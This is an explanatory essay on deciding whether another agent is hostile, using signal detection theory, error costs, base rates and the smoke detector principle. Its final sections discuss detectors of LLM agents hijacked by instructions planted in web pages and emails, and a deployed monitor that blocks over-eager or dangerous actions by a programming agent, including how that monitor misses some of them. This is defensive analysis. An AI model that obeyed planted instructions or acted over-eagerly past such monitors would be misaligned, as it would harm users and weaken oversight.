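# Deciding whether another agent is hostile when missed threats and false alarms have unequal costs

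## The two ways to be wrong about another agent's intentions

Deciding whether another agent is hostile is a yes-or-no judgment on incomplete evidence. Both the judge and the agent being judged may be people, animals, states or software. An agent is hostile if it intends to harm the judge or those the judge protects, and harmless otherwise. Nobody can observe an intention directly, so the judge must rely on outward signs, such as a facial expression, a flight path or an odd series of requests, and will sometimes be wrong.

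A judge makes a miss by treating a hostile agent as harmless, and raises a false alarm by treating a harmless agent as hostile. With the two correct judgments, this makes four possible outcomes.

| | The other agent is hostile | The other agent is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge treats it as hostile** | Hit: the judge stops an attacker | False alarm: the judge turns on an innocent party |
| **Judge treats it as harmless** | Miss: the attacker gets through | Correct rejection: both go about their business |

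The two errors rarely do equal harm. *The evolution of error* (Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues, 2013) illustrates this with smoke alarms. Engineers make them so sensitive that burnt toast can set them off, because silence during a real fire would be far worse. Error management theory applies the same reasoning to the biases of evolved minds. The paper also cites the political psychologist Philip Tetlock's argument that a state does better to overestimate its rivals' aggressive intentions than to assume they are benign and risk an attack. But a false alarm can be the worse error. A missile crew that mistakes an airliner for a hostile aircraft may kill everyone aboard.

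### Why no cut-off removes both errors

Signs of hostility are ambiguous. A scowl, for example, may mean a threat or only intense concentration (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015, *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*). The usual way to picture this is to reduce all the evidence about an agent to one score, which tends to be higher for hostile agents. A plot of how often each score occurs among harmless agents forms a hump, often close to a normal distribution. Hostile agents form a second hump further to the right. Where the humps overlap, a score could have come from either group.

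Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, use glaucoma, a disease that usually goes with high pressure in the eye, as an example of ambiguous evidence. In their hypothetical figures, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. Judging people has the added difficulty that they try to hide what they feel, which *Possessing potential weapons (still) heightens anger perception* gives as one reason why reading emotions is so imprecise. An attacker, for example, has every reason to look like an ordinary visitor.

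Better analysis reduces the overlap but does not eliminate it. CREATE (2022), a centre for research on terrorism risk at the University of Southern California, considered the algorithms that help decide which air passengers get extra screening or whose name goes on a watch list. It says that dangerous and non-dangerous people will overlap on the predictive index however accurate the algorithm is. Taken literally, that is too strong, because perfect evidence would separate the groups completely, but nobody has perfect evidence of intentions.

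So the judge has to draw a line and treat everything above it as hostile. Lowering the line catches more attackers but also more innocents, and raising it does the reverse. Swets and colleagues give illustrative numbers for breast-cancer screening. Suppose doctors order further tests whenever the probability of cancer exceeds 5 per cent, and that this catches 80 of every 100 cancers while alarming 20 of every 100 women without cancer. Lowering the threshold to 2 per cent might catch 95 of the 100 cancers, but it would alarm 50 of the 100 women without cancer. The test is equally accurate at both thresholds, and only better evidence, meaning humps that overlap less, can reduce both errors at once.

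### A software agent that meets strangers

Suppose a company runs a software agent that deals with unfamiliar agents, 2 in every 100 of which intend to attack. The software agent either admits each newcomer or cuts it off. Admitting an attacker costs the company 100 units, cutting off a harmless agent costs 1 unit in lost business, and correct decisions cost nothing.

Before deciding, the software agent computes an evidence score for the newcomer. Scores of harmless agents follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of hostile agents a normal distribution with mean 1.5 and the same standard deviation. Among 1,000 newcomers there will be on average 20 attackers and 980 harmless agents. Three possible cut-offs give these results:

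| Cut off every agent scoring above | Attackers caught | Harmless agents cut off | Attackers admitted, of 20 | Harmless agents cut off, of 980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 50% | about 1 | 490 |
| 0.75 | 77% | 23% | about 5 | about 222 |
| 1.5 | 50% | 7% | 10 | about 65 |

Admitting everyone would cost 2,000 units per 1,000 newcomers, and cutting everyone off would cost 980. Total suspicion therefore beats total trust, even though 98 per cent of the strangers are harmless. A formula that weighs the costs against the base rate shows whether any threshold does better than both policies, and which threshold does best.

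The example is simpler than real cases. Its two curves have the same width, but Ashby and Wenger (2023) point out in *Statistical Decision Theory* that many experiments yield lopsided results, so researchers often use a model in which one curve is wider than the other. The attackers in the example also don't study the cut-off and adapt to it, as real attackers might.

### The terms

The base rate is the share of hostile agents among all those encountered, before any evidence about a particular one. In the example it is 2 in 100. With the same evidence, an agent is more likely to be hostile where the base rate is higher. An agent that scores 1.5 has about a 6 per cent chance of being hostile at this company, and about a 75 per cent chance at one where half of all newcomers are attackers.

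Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The software agent has a d′ of 1.5. A guard who watches a gate under a bright lamp has a higher d′ than the same guard in fog. At a d′ of zero the curves coincide, and the evidence is worthless. (In medicine "sensitivity" usually means the proportion of sick people whom a test picks up. In signal detection theory that proportion is the hit rate, the share of hostile agents judged hostile. Its counterpart, the false-alarm rate, is the share of harmless agents judged hostile.)

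The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off on the scale of evidence. Two guards with equally good eyes may have different criteria, so that one shouts at a rustle in the hedge and the other waits for a footstep. The first guard has the lower criterion and so gives more "hostile" verdicts, both correct and incorrect. By convention, c is zero midway between the two curves, which is a score of 0.75 in the example. Cut-offs at 0 and 1.5 therefore have c values of −0.75 and +0.75, respectively.

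The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the other agent is hostile, divided by its probability if the agent is harmless. In the example, a score of 1.5 is about three times as probable from a hostile agent as from a harmless one, so its likelihood ratio is about 3. A score of 0.75 has a ratio of exactly 1, so it should not change anyone's estimate of how likely the agent is to be hostile.

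The threshold is the probability of hostility above which the judge acts as if the other agent were hostile. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast gives more than a 30 per cent chance of rain has a threshold of 0.3. Many writers also use "threshold" for the criterion, which is the cut-off on the evidence scale. This is confusing because one can change while the other stays the same. If attackers become more common, a judge who keeps the same threshold has to lower the criterion, because weaker evidence is now enough to reach the same probability.

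Sensitivity (d′) and the criterion together determine the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, and the theory's main practical use is to estimate the two separately from those rates. According to Ashby and Wenger, thousands of applications support this separation. Experimenters mostly change sensitivity when they make a signal stronger, and mostly change the criterion when they alter the rewards and penalties. Ashby and Wenger's qualifier "mostly" matters for hostility, where fear or anger might affect both.

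### Origins in radar and statistics

Ashby and Wenger trace the terms "hit", "miss" and "false alarm" to the Second World War, when a crew might have to decide whether to drop a depth charge on what could be an enemy submarine. The statistical groundwork dates from 1933, when Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson distinguished two errors in testing a hypothesis, rejecting it when it is true and keeping it when it is false. If the hypothesis is that no enemy is present, the first error is a false alarm and the second is a miss.

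In the early 1950s the two strands met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Michigan. At Michigan's Electronic Defense Group, Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall wrote the mathematics of ideal detectors, and Wilson "Spike" Tanner applied it to human perception (Acoustics Today, 2021). In *The theory of signal detectability*, Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954) considered an observer who receives a fluctuating voltage and must decide whether it is noise alone or noise with a signal in it. They showed that, under each of the several definitions of "best" then in use, the best receiver computes the likelihood ratio. The observer answers yes when the ratio exceeds a chosen level. The mathematics of detection does not determine that level, and Peterson and colleagues left it to the observer, whose choice would depend on the tolerable false-alarm rate, the prior probabilities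 and the relative importance of the errors.

The next article in the same journal issue, Tanner and Swets's *The human use of information* (1954), applied the idea to human vision. In two experiments, observers tended towards the behaviour that maximises expected gain. Two months later, their *A decision-making theory of visual detection* made the case to psychologists, with experiments on detecting a light against a uniformly lit background. In the new account, the observer chooses where to set the criterion for reporting a light, whereas the older view held that a sensation goes unnoticed unless it crosses a fixed limit built into the senses. Later, however, Lynn and colleagues cited several experiments in which people did not easily adapt their criterion to the actual payoffs.

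David Green and John Swets gathered the theory into a 1966 textbook, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*, and Swets later helped bring it into medical diagnosis. By 2000, Swets and colleagues were treating "Is that plane intending to attack this ship?" as the same kind of question as whether a patient has cancer or a suitcase contains explosives. They also complained that many fields still did not use the methods.

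### Probability, action and blame

Three questions about a suspicious stranger are easy to confuse: how likely the stranger is to be hostile, whether to treat it as hostile, and whether it is to blame for anything.

The probability that an agent is hostile depends only on the evidence and the base rate, not on how much harm an attack would do. A good estimate is calibrated, meaning that of all the agents the judge gives a 6 per cent chance of being hostile, about 6 in 100 turn out to be hostile.

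A probability estimate "is merely that", as Swets and colleagues put it, until somebody turns it into a decision, and that decision does depend on costs. The newcomer that scores 1.5 has a 6 per cent chance of being an attacker, so it is very probably harmless. Yet admitting it has an expected cost of about 6 units (a 6 per cent chance of losing 100), while cutting it off has an expected cost of a little under 1. The software agent should cut it off, and can do so without believing that the newcomer is hostile. Doctors reason in this way when they order a biopsy for a woman who most likely does not have cancer.

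The company's reasons for shutting out newcomers with that score are not evidence that any of them deserves blame. About 94 of every 100 have done nothing wrong and intend nothing wrong, and no court would convict on a 6 per cent probability of guilt. The mathematics of detection applies to trials too, since a defendant is either guilty or innocent and the evidence is noisy, but a court's errors have different consequences, so it needs a much higher threshold. An agent can also be hostile without being to blame. A soldier who mistakes a friendly patrol for the enemy and prepares to fire on it is hostile to that patrol, but may have made an honest mistake.

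Some experimental evidence suggests that wanting to punish makes people worse at telling enemies from friends. Becker, Mortensen and colleagues (2011), in *Signal Detection on the Battlefield*, had 249 students sort faces into enemies and friends by a letter, E or F, that flashed up for a twentieth of a second or less between two showings of the face. Beforehand, some students imagined being ambushed in a foreign city, some imagined a chance to take revenge on a fighter who had ambushed a friend, and a control group imagined visiting a market. The students who imagined being ambushed told the letters apart better than those who imagined revenge. Both groups were more inclined than the control group to call Arab men enemies, although the experimenters had told everyone that ethnicity was no guide. The difference in accuracy was modest, and Becker and colleagues describe the drop under revenge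 as only a trend. The results may also not apply to soldiers who have been through a real ambush.

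## Calculating the threshold from costs and base rates

A judge who knows what each error costs can calculate the threshold. For the company's software agent, let p be the probability that a newcomer is hostile, given both the base rate and the score. Let C_M be the cost of a miss and C_FA the cost of a false alarm, and assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing.

Cutting the newcomer off is a mistake only if it is harmless. That has probability 1 − p, so cutting it off has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FA. Admitting the newcomer is a mistake only if it is hostile, so admitting it has an expected cost of p × C_M. The software agent should therefore cut the newcomer off when

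p × C_M > (1 − p) × C_FA

Moving the terms that contain p to one side gives p × (C_FA + C_M) > C_FA, and dividing gives the rule:

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_M)

The right-hand side is the threshold. If the two errors cost the same, the threshold is one half, and the judge should choose the more likely answer. At the company, a miss costs 100 and a false alarm costs 1, so the threshold is 1/101, or just under 1 per cent. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the costs, so the company can measure both in dollars or both in hours. The base rate affects the decision only through p.

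### From the threshold to a cut-off on the score

The software agent sees scores, so it needs the same rule in terms of evidence. The easiest route is through odds, meaning the probability that the newcomer is hostile divided by the probability that it is harmless. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The odds beforehand are the hostile share over the harmless share, here 2/98. The threshold, written as odds, is C_FA/C_M, here 1/100. So the evidence justifies acting when its likelihood ratio exceeds

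(harmless share / hostile share) × (C_FA / C_M)

For the company, the cut-off is 49 × 0.01 = 0.49. The rarity of attackers raises it by a factor of 49, but the cost of an attack lowers it by a factor of 100. Because the cut-off is below 1, the software agent should turn away even some newcomers whose scores are more typical of harmless agents than of hostile ones.

*The Paranoid Optimist* (Haselton and Nettle, 2006) takes this formula from Green and Swets's textbook and applies it to an animal that has to tell snakes from sticks. In the example, there are nine sticks to every snake, and moving away needlessly costs 1 unit. If letting a snake come close also costs 1 unit, the animal should move only when the evidence is at least nine times as probable from a snake as from a stick. If letting a snake come close costs 50 units, the animal should move even when the evidence is five times as probable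 from a stick as from a snake.

The last step turns the likelihood ratio into a score. When both curves are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and their centres lie at 0 and d′, a score x has a likelihood ratio of e^(d′x − d′²/2). Setting that equal to the cut-off and taking logarithms gives

x = d′/2 + ln(cut-off) / d′

The first term is the midpoint between the curves, and the second shifts the criterion away from it. With a d′ of 1.5 and a likelihood-ratio cut-off of 0.49, x is 0.75 − 0.48, or 0.27, and c is −0.48. The formula assumes that the curves have equal width. If the hostile curve is wider, the likelihood-ratio rule still holds, but very low scores may indicate hostility as well as very high ones. In that case the judge needs two cut-offs on the score.

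The table compares the best cut-off with three simpler policies.

| Policy | Attackers caught | Harmless agents cut off | Expected cost per encounter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everyone | 0% | 0% | 2.00 |
| Cut off only if hostility is likelier than not (score above 3.34) | 3% | 0.04% | 1.94 |
| Cut off everyone | 100% | 100% | 0.98 |
| Cut off if hostility has a probability above 1% (score above 0.27) | 89% | 39% | 0.60 |

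Turning newcomers away only when they are more likely than not to be hostile is barely better than admitting everyone, because few attackers produce a score strong enough to overcome prior odds of 49 to 1 against hostility. The best policy turns away 39 per cent of harmless newcomers, but no other cut-off has a lower average cost with this evidence. The average cost per encounter is 0.62 with a cut-off at 0 and 0.68 with one at 0.75, so the company can choose any cut-off in that region and do nearly as well as the best policy.

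### What belongs in each cost

The 100 and the 1 are differences between outcomes. The cost of a miss is how much worse off the judge is for admitting a hostile agent than for cutting that same agent off. The cost of a false alarm is how much worse off the judge is for cutting off a harmless agent than for admitting it. Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017), in *The erroneous signals of detection theory*, write the likelihood-ratio formula this way, with a payoff for each of the four outcomes and a subtraction in place of each cost. Benefits therefore count as well, as Johnson and colleagues point out about error management theory. If catching an attacker also shows the company a weakness worth 20 units to fix, a miss costs 120. (Whether to add the harm to a wrongly accused newcomer is a choice that the algebra leaves open.)

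A response usually costs something even when it is right. In *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* (2005), the evolutionary psychiatrist Randolph Nesse considers an impala that hears a noise behind a bush and has to decide whether to run. Running uses the same energy whether or not there is a lion. Nesse's rule is to run when the probability of a lion exceeds the cost of running divided by the cost of an attack. This is equivalent to the threshold C_FA / (C_FA + C_M). The cost of a false alarm, C_FA, is the cost of running. An impala that fails to run from a lion suffers the attack but saves the cost of running, so the net cost of a miss, C_M, is the cost of the attack minus the cost of running. The denominator therefore equals the cost of the attack.

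The two conventions are easy to confuse. In one worked example, Nesse sets the costs at 1 and 10 and uses a ratio of 1/11, but the payoffs in his table give 1/9. Haselton and Nettle print a cut-off of 0.82 for a snake example with a cost of 10 units, but their stated costs give 0.90. Neither slip affects their arguments.

Many responses prevent only part of the harm. Nesse (2004), in *What's Your Law?*, therefore compares the cost of a defence with how much it reduces expected harm. Suppose attackers have usually done half their damage by the time the software agent cuts them off. The response then saves 50 units instead of 100, so the threshold doubles to about 2 per cent and the cut-off on the score rises from 0.27 to 0.74. If a response saves nothing, its threshold is 100 per cent, no matter how dangerous the attacker is.

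The response itself can also do harm. Fever helps fight infection, but a high fever can cause seizures, and diarrhoea can kill through fluid loss. Nesse argues that in such cases the body should stop somewhat short of the level that would otherwise be best, because overshooting is so dangerous. Similarly, a judge's response might provoke a hostile agent into doing more damage than it had planned. This risk makes a hit less valuable and so raises the threshold.

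Some responses can vary in strength, as when the company slows a newcomer's requests instead of cutting it off. Nesse's rule is then to keep strengthening the response until a little more of it would add more cost than it saves. In his illustrative model, as the defence gets stronger, its cost rises in a straight line while the harm falls steeply at first and then levels off. The best level of defence is about 4.4 units, with a total cost of 0.44. Three units too little raises the total to 0.75, while three units too much raises it only to 0.50. An animal that cannot hit the right level exactly should therefore aim a little high, unless the cost rises sharply just above that level, as it does with fever.

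Irreversible losses are the hardest to quantify, but even death has a finite cost in Trimmer and colleagues' model. Their imaginary animal uses one unit of food reserves at each step and gains two if it forages. It dies if its reserves run out or if it forages while a predator is present, and it succeeds if it builds up ten units, enough to breed. Suppose it has five units and a predator is present one time in ten. Its chance of eventually succeeding is 86 per cent if it flees, 90 per cent if it forages safely, and zero if a predator catches it. A miss therefore costs 0.86, the chance of success the animal would have had if it had fled. A false alarm costs about 0.05, which puts the threshold for fleeing at roughly a 5 per cent chance that a predator is present. Irreversibility can also raise the cost of a false alarm, since a missile can't be recalled after it is fired, whereas the company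 can readmit a newcomer the next day.

### When a cost estimate is wrong by a factor of ten

A judge can only estimate the cost of an attack, and may easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Suppose a missed attack actually costs the company 100 units, but the software agent uses a different figure.

| Assumed cost of a miss | Threshold | Cut-off on the score | Attackers caught | Harmless agents cut off | Actual cost per encounter |
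|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 1.81 | 38% | 4% | 1.28 |
| 100 (correct) | 1.0% | 0.27 | 89% | 39% | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | −1.26 | 99.7% | 90% | 0.88 |

An error in the estimated cost of a missed threat changes the threshold by almost the same factor. The same error in the cost of a false alarm has the opposite effect, because the threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs.

A judge who is unsure of the costs should work out whether admitting everyone or cutting everyone off would cost less, and lean towards that policy. In this example, underestimating the danger is worse than exaggerating it, because it pushes the software agent towards admitting everyone, which costs 2.00 per encounter, rather than towards cutting everyone off, which costs 0.98. Playing safe is not always better, though. If only 2 newcomers in 1,000 were attackers, admitting everyone would cost just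 0.20, and exaggerating the danger would be the worse mistake. Overestimating the cost of a miss tenfold would then raise the actual cost from 0.16 to 0.41, while underestimating it tenfold would raise the actual cost only to 0.19.

### The smoke detector principle

When responding takes few resources and the danger is great, even very weak evidence justifies a response under the formula, and most responses may be unnecessary. Nesse calls this the smoke detector principle. He dates its first clear statement to *Why We Get Sick*, his 1994 book with George Williams, and he used the name as the title of a 2001 paper. Nesse writes in *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry* that he "could not at first believe" his calculations.

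In the 2005 paper, a panicked flight uses 300 kilocalories and an attack on an animal that stays put does harm equivalent to losing 300,000. If flight gives complete protection, the animal should run whenever the probability of a predator exceeds 1 in 1,000. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, uses 100 and 10,000 calories, which gives a threshold of 1 in 100. He concludes that 999 flights in 1,000, or 99 in 100, will be false alarms. Those proportions hold only for noises that just reach the threshold. Louder noises are more likely to come from lions, so the proportion of false alarms across all flights is somewhat lower. For the software agent, about 96 per cent of cut-offs are mistakes, not 99.

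The 2005 paper also works through some cases in full. The results depend on how common the danger is and how well the evidence separates it from harmless noise.

| Share of cues that come from real danger | Cost of harm relative to the defence | d′ | Harmless cues that set off the defence | Share of all responses that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 2 | 58% | 37% |
| 50% | 1,000 | 2 | 99% | 50% |
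| 10% | 1,000 | 2 | 91% | 89% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 4 | 21% | 65% |

When d′ doubles, Nesse's formula gives a false-alarm rate of 21 per cent, which is the figure consistent with the 65 per cent in his last column. He writes instead that the rate stays the same, and he describes the gain as small. Better evidence in fact helps a great deal. An impala that heard this well could ignore most of the harmless noises that used to make it bolt, even though most of its remaining alarms would be false.

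The principle implies that a judge with a high rate of false alarms is not necessarily faulty or irrational. To tell whether it is well adjusted, one would need to know the actual costs and how much the curves overlap, and Nesse reports that he could find no data on how signals and noise are distributed for any biological defence. He also thinks that some defences misfire. After a panic attack, people react as though they had met a real danger, which makes them more cautious and more prone to further attacks. Nesse suggests that panic disorder may be such a feedback loop. Any judge that treats its own false alarms as evidence of danger could enter the same kind of loop, because it would keep raising its estimate of the base rate.

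### Whether a large enough imagined loss justifies any suspicion

Nesse calls his principle a restatement of Pascal's Wager, the argument that one should believe in God, however unlikely his existence, because so much is at stake. The comparison points to a weakness in the principle. As the cost of a miss grows, the threshold shrinks towards zero, so anyone who imagines a terrible enough attack can justify acting against anybody. If the company's security chief insists that an attack would cost a million units, the best cut-off falls to a score of −5.87, and only about two harmless newcomers in a billion would get in. The decision then depends on a made-up cost, and the evidence makes no practical difference.

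Part of the answer is that the cost of a miss is an average over hostile agents, so the worst case is weighted by its probability. If 1 attacker in 10,000 does a million units of damage and the others do 100 each, the average is about 200. That gives a threshold of 0.5 per cent, compared with one in a million using the security chief's figure. Someone who thinks catastrophic attackers are more common than that should explain why.

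Averaging fails, however, if imagined losses can grow faster than their probabilities shrink. The usual reply is that losses are bounded: a company worth 50,000 units cannot itself lose more than that, so its threshold cannot fall below about 0.002 per cent. But even at that threshold, with a d′ of 1.5, the company would still admit fewer than 1 in 10,000 harmless newcomers. For a judge who protects millions of lives, the bound on losses would be higher still.

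Another way to stop the slide is to ignore very small probabilities. Adler (2007), in *Why De Minimis?*, says such rules are common in American risk regulation and defines them as rules that make a decision depend on whether an outcome's probability is above or below some low level. But small risks add up. An agent that ignores a 1-in-10,000 danger in each of 10,000 separate encounters has a 63 per cent chance of meeting it at least once.

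A stronger reply is that false alarms can have extreme costs too. A judge who imagines the worst about admitting a stranger should also imagine the worst about attacking an innocent one, who may have powerful friends. If both costs rise a thousandfold, the threshold doesn't change. False alarms do serious harm even with smoke detectors. Cleary, Grosshandler and Chernovsky, in *Smoke Detector Response to Nuisance Aerosols*, a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, say that staying silent when there is no threat matters as much in a detector as responding to a fire in time. Nuisance alarms are the main reason people deliberately disable their smoke alarms, according to National Fire Protection Association figures cited in Campus Safety's *The Quest for Smoke Detection Perfection*. About two-thirds of fire deaths happen in homes without a working alarm. That figure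 presumably includes homes that never had one, so it doesn't measure the harm from disabling them, but enough false alarms can clearly lead people to miss a real fire.

Small costs also add up. Many towns ban parking beside fire hydrants, although Nesse estimates that the chance of firefighters needing a given hydrant on a given day is below 1 in 100,000. If a day's parking is worth 10 dollars, the ban is worth its cost only if a blocked hydrant would add more than a million dollars to the fire damage. Nesse suspects that towns would be safer if they installed parking meters beside hydrants and gave the money to the fire department, though he offers no full calculation.

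The formula, even with the costs of both errors included, supports treating everyone as a possible attacker if the loss is real and large and the response costs almost nothing. Airports scan every passenger's bag for this reason. The objection is strongest when someone uses an imagined catastrophe to justify a costly response.

Repeated decisions give a further reason for restraint. Schneier, in *Fear and Overreaction*, relays the example of an animal that burns 100 calories each time it flees a 1-in-100 chance of being eaten, and so burns 10,000 calories over 100 flights. Each flight may be worthwhile on its own, but an animal that cannot find 10,000 calories will starve. The standard formula treats each decision as if it were the only one. In Trimmer and colleagues' model of repeated decisions, as the chance of a predator rises from 5 to 10 to 20 per cent per step, the animal does best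 to require stronger evidence before it flees, whereas the standard formula has it flee more readily. An animal that flees goes hungry and has to forage later, when a predator is just as likely to be about. Frequent danger also makes the animal's future less valuable, so it gains less by fleeing. *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls* (2023), a model of animals that listen to other species' warnings, also starts with the single-decision rule and then modifies it to allow for shrinking energy reserves.

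The reversal holds only if the danger persists and the response drains the judge's reserves. An animal that expects the predators to leave soon should hide and eat later, and if the response doesn't drain reserves, the standard result returns. Whether the reversal applies to the company therefore depends on its finances. A rich company can turn strangers away indefinitely and lose only their business, but a company that needs new customers to survive would fail if it turned away everyone who might ruin it.

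## Screening many agents when few are hostile

At its best cut-off, the company's software agent catches 89 per cent of attackers, but a newcomer it cuts off has only about a 4 per cent chance of being an attacker. Mistaking the first figure for the second is known as the base-rate fallacy. It confuses the hit rate, which is the probability of an alarm if an agent is hostile, with the probability that an agent is hostile if there is an alarm.

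Here is what happens to 1,000 newcomers on average:

| | Attackers | Harmless agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cut off** | 18 | 384 | 402 |
| **Admitted** | 2 | 596 | 598 |
| **Total** | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The hit rate comes from the first column: 18 attackers caught out of 20. Someone who wants to know about a newcomer that has just been cut off needs the first row, where only 18 of the 402 are attackers. About 96 per cent of the alarms are false. Bayes' rule gives the same answer without a table. If b is the base rate, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

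share of alarms that are real = (b × H) / (b × H + (1 − b) × F)

which here is 0.0178 / 0.402, or 0.044. Engineers call this share the precision of a detector. An alarm does carry information, since it roughly doubles the chance that a newcomer is an attacker, from 2 to 4.4 per cent. It just starts from a very low figure.

### Why the best threshold gives mostly false alarms

The threshold is optimal because a false alarm costs 1 unit and a miss costs 100. The 384 false alarms cost the company 384 units, and the 18 hits save it about 1,800. Alarms would be more reliable if the company cut off only newcomers that were more likely than not to be hostile. About six in ten alarms would then be correct, but 19 of the 20 attackers would get in.

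This works only because cutting someone off does little harm and is easy to undo. Suppose the company considers a harsher response, such as disabling the newcomer's own systems, which would do 50 units of damage if the newcomer were harmless. The threshold is then 50/150, or 33 per cent, and the 4 per cent chance of hostility indicated by an alarm is far below that. The software agent would need a score above 2.88, instead of 0.27, to use the harsher response. It would use it on about four newcomers in 1,000, and roughly half of those would be harmless. An alarm set for a mild response therefore can't justify a severe one, so a company that wants both needs two cut-offs.

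*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same problem in computer security, where acting on every alarm is costly and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes policies of waiting before responding.

### Detectors of intruders and hijacked agents

The best-known analysis of the problem is Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small computer network that logs 1,000,000 records and suffers two intrusions a day, each of which leaves traces in about ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events, of which two are intrusions.

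Suppose a detector monitors 100,000 harmless events and two intrusions a day. If it catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on only 1 harmless event in 100,000, about 66 per cent of its alarms are real. If the hit rate drops to 70 per cent, that share falls only to 58 per cent. But if the detector still catches every intrusion and the false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, there are 100 false alarms a day and only about 2 per cent of alarms are real. Axelsson concluded that the limiting factor for such a detector is its ability to suppress false alarms, not its ability to recognise intrusions. In the published tests he examined, several detectors had false-alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high for his scenario, though a few of the best came close to the required rate.

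He acknowledged that his base rate was an assumption, but it would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion. Even with twenty intrusions a day instead of two, only 17 per cent of alarms would be real if there were still 100 false alarms.

The same arithmetic applies to AI agents that read web pages and emails, where an attacker can plant instructions that hijack the agent. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested detectors that read the record of an agent's actions and flag hijacked sessions. One detector gave a hijacked session a higher score than a clean one 88 per cent of the time. If the scores follow normal curves of equal width, that is a d′ of about 1.65, slightly better than the 1.5 in the running example. At a base rate of 2 per cent, 7.6 per cent of its alerts were real, or about 12 false alerts for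 each true one.

The detector would look much better in a typical test. In the eleven earlier evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16 and 86 per cent of the test cases. If half the sessions were hijacked, 80 per cent of alerts would be real at the same hit and false-alarm rates. At a 2 per cent base rate, the share of real alerts ranged from 3.9 to 11.7 per cent, depending on how many of the harmless sessions resembled attacks.

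Even a much better detector gives mostly false alarms once hostile inputs are rare enough. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) reports a detector for which 89 per cent of alarms are real when 1 input in 10 contains planted instructions, but only 7 per cent are real when 1 in 1,000 does.

False alarms also accumulate when a detector checks several texts during one task. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) ran fifteen released detectors on text returned by an agent's tools and known to be harmless. One widely used type of detector flagged about 30 per cent of these texts. Since tasks involved an average of three or four texts, it would have blocked 69 per cent of tasks. Another detector flagged the message "Password updated." Across all fifteen, false-alarm rates ranged from zero to over 90 per cent.

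The zero false-alarm rates are encouraging, but Liu used only 339 harmless texts from one benchmark and 1,533 from another. To be 95 per cent confident that a detector meets Axelsson's standard of 1 false alarm in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 harmless cases with none.

### Estimating the base rate when only suspects are checked

These calculations need a base rate, but most organisations investigate only the cases their detector flags. Suppose the company investigates the 402 newcomers it cut off and confirms that 18 were attackers. Dividing 18 by 402 gives 4.5 per cent, which is far too high because the flagged newcomers are not a fair sample of all newcomers. Dividing 18 by all 1,000 newcomers gives 1.8 per cent, which is too low because it leaves out the attackers who got in.

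The correct estimate is 1.8 per cent divided by the hit rate of 0.89, which gives 2 per cent. But the company can't learn its hit rate from flagged cases, because none of its misses are among them.

One solution is to investigate a random sample of admitted newcomers. This takes many checks, because only about 1 in 270 of them is an attacker. If the company checks 300 and finds none, it can be fairly confident that fewer than 1 per cent of those it admitted are hostile. That means at most about 6 missed attackers per 1,000 newcomers, and a base rate between 1.8 and 2.4 per cent.

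Screeners can estimate a detector's hit rate by planting known attackers and counting how many it catches. Many countries require airports to do this with Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of guns or explosives into X-ray images of real luggage (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*). The resulting hit rate applies to real attackers only as far as they resemble the planted ones.

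If the company knows both its hit rate and its false-alarm rate, it can also work backwards from the share of newcomers flagged, without investigating anyone:

base rate = (share flagged − F) / (H − F)

Estimating the base rate this way is risky when hostile agents are rare. In the example, nearly all the flags are false alarms, so if the company's figure for F is one percentage point too low, its estimate of the base rate doubles to about 4 per cent.

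### Adding a second test

A second test can remove many false alarms if its errors are independent of the first test's. Suppose the software agent gives the 402 suspects another test with the same hit and false-alarm rates, based on different evidence, and cuts off only those that fail both. It then cuts off 16 attackers and about 150 harmless agents. The share of alarms that are real rises from 4.4 to 9.5 per cent, but two more attackers get in. The average cost per encounter falls slightly, from 0.60 to 0.57, before counting the cost of the second test.

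The company can do better by giving every newcomer both tests and adding the two scores, because a newcomer that narrowly passes one test may fail the other badly. With the best cut-off on the total, the cost falls to 0.39. Only about 7 per cent of alarms are then real, a smaller share than under the two-failures rule, so the share of real alarms is a poor guide to which policy is best.

Two tests that rely on the same evidence will tend to make the same mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for a deployed detector that blocks dangerous-looking actions by Claude Code, the AI company's programming agent. The detector was tuned mainly to catch over-eager behaviour and honest mistakes, so most of what it catches is not hostile in the sense used here, though it also guards against hijacking. A quick first check flags suspicious actions, and a slower second check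 reasons about the same input before deciding.

| | False alarms on 10,000 real actions | Misses on 52 real dangerous actions |
|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% |

The second check clears about 95 per cent of the first check's false alarms, but also about 11 per cent of the dangerous actions that the first check caught. Assuming that 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, the second check raises the share of alarms that are real from about 1 per cent to 17 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the detector identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. A third check of the same transcript might well repeat that mistake, whereas asking the user would provide new evidence.

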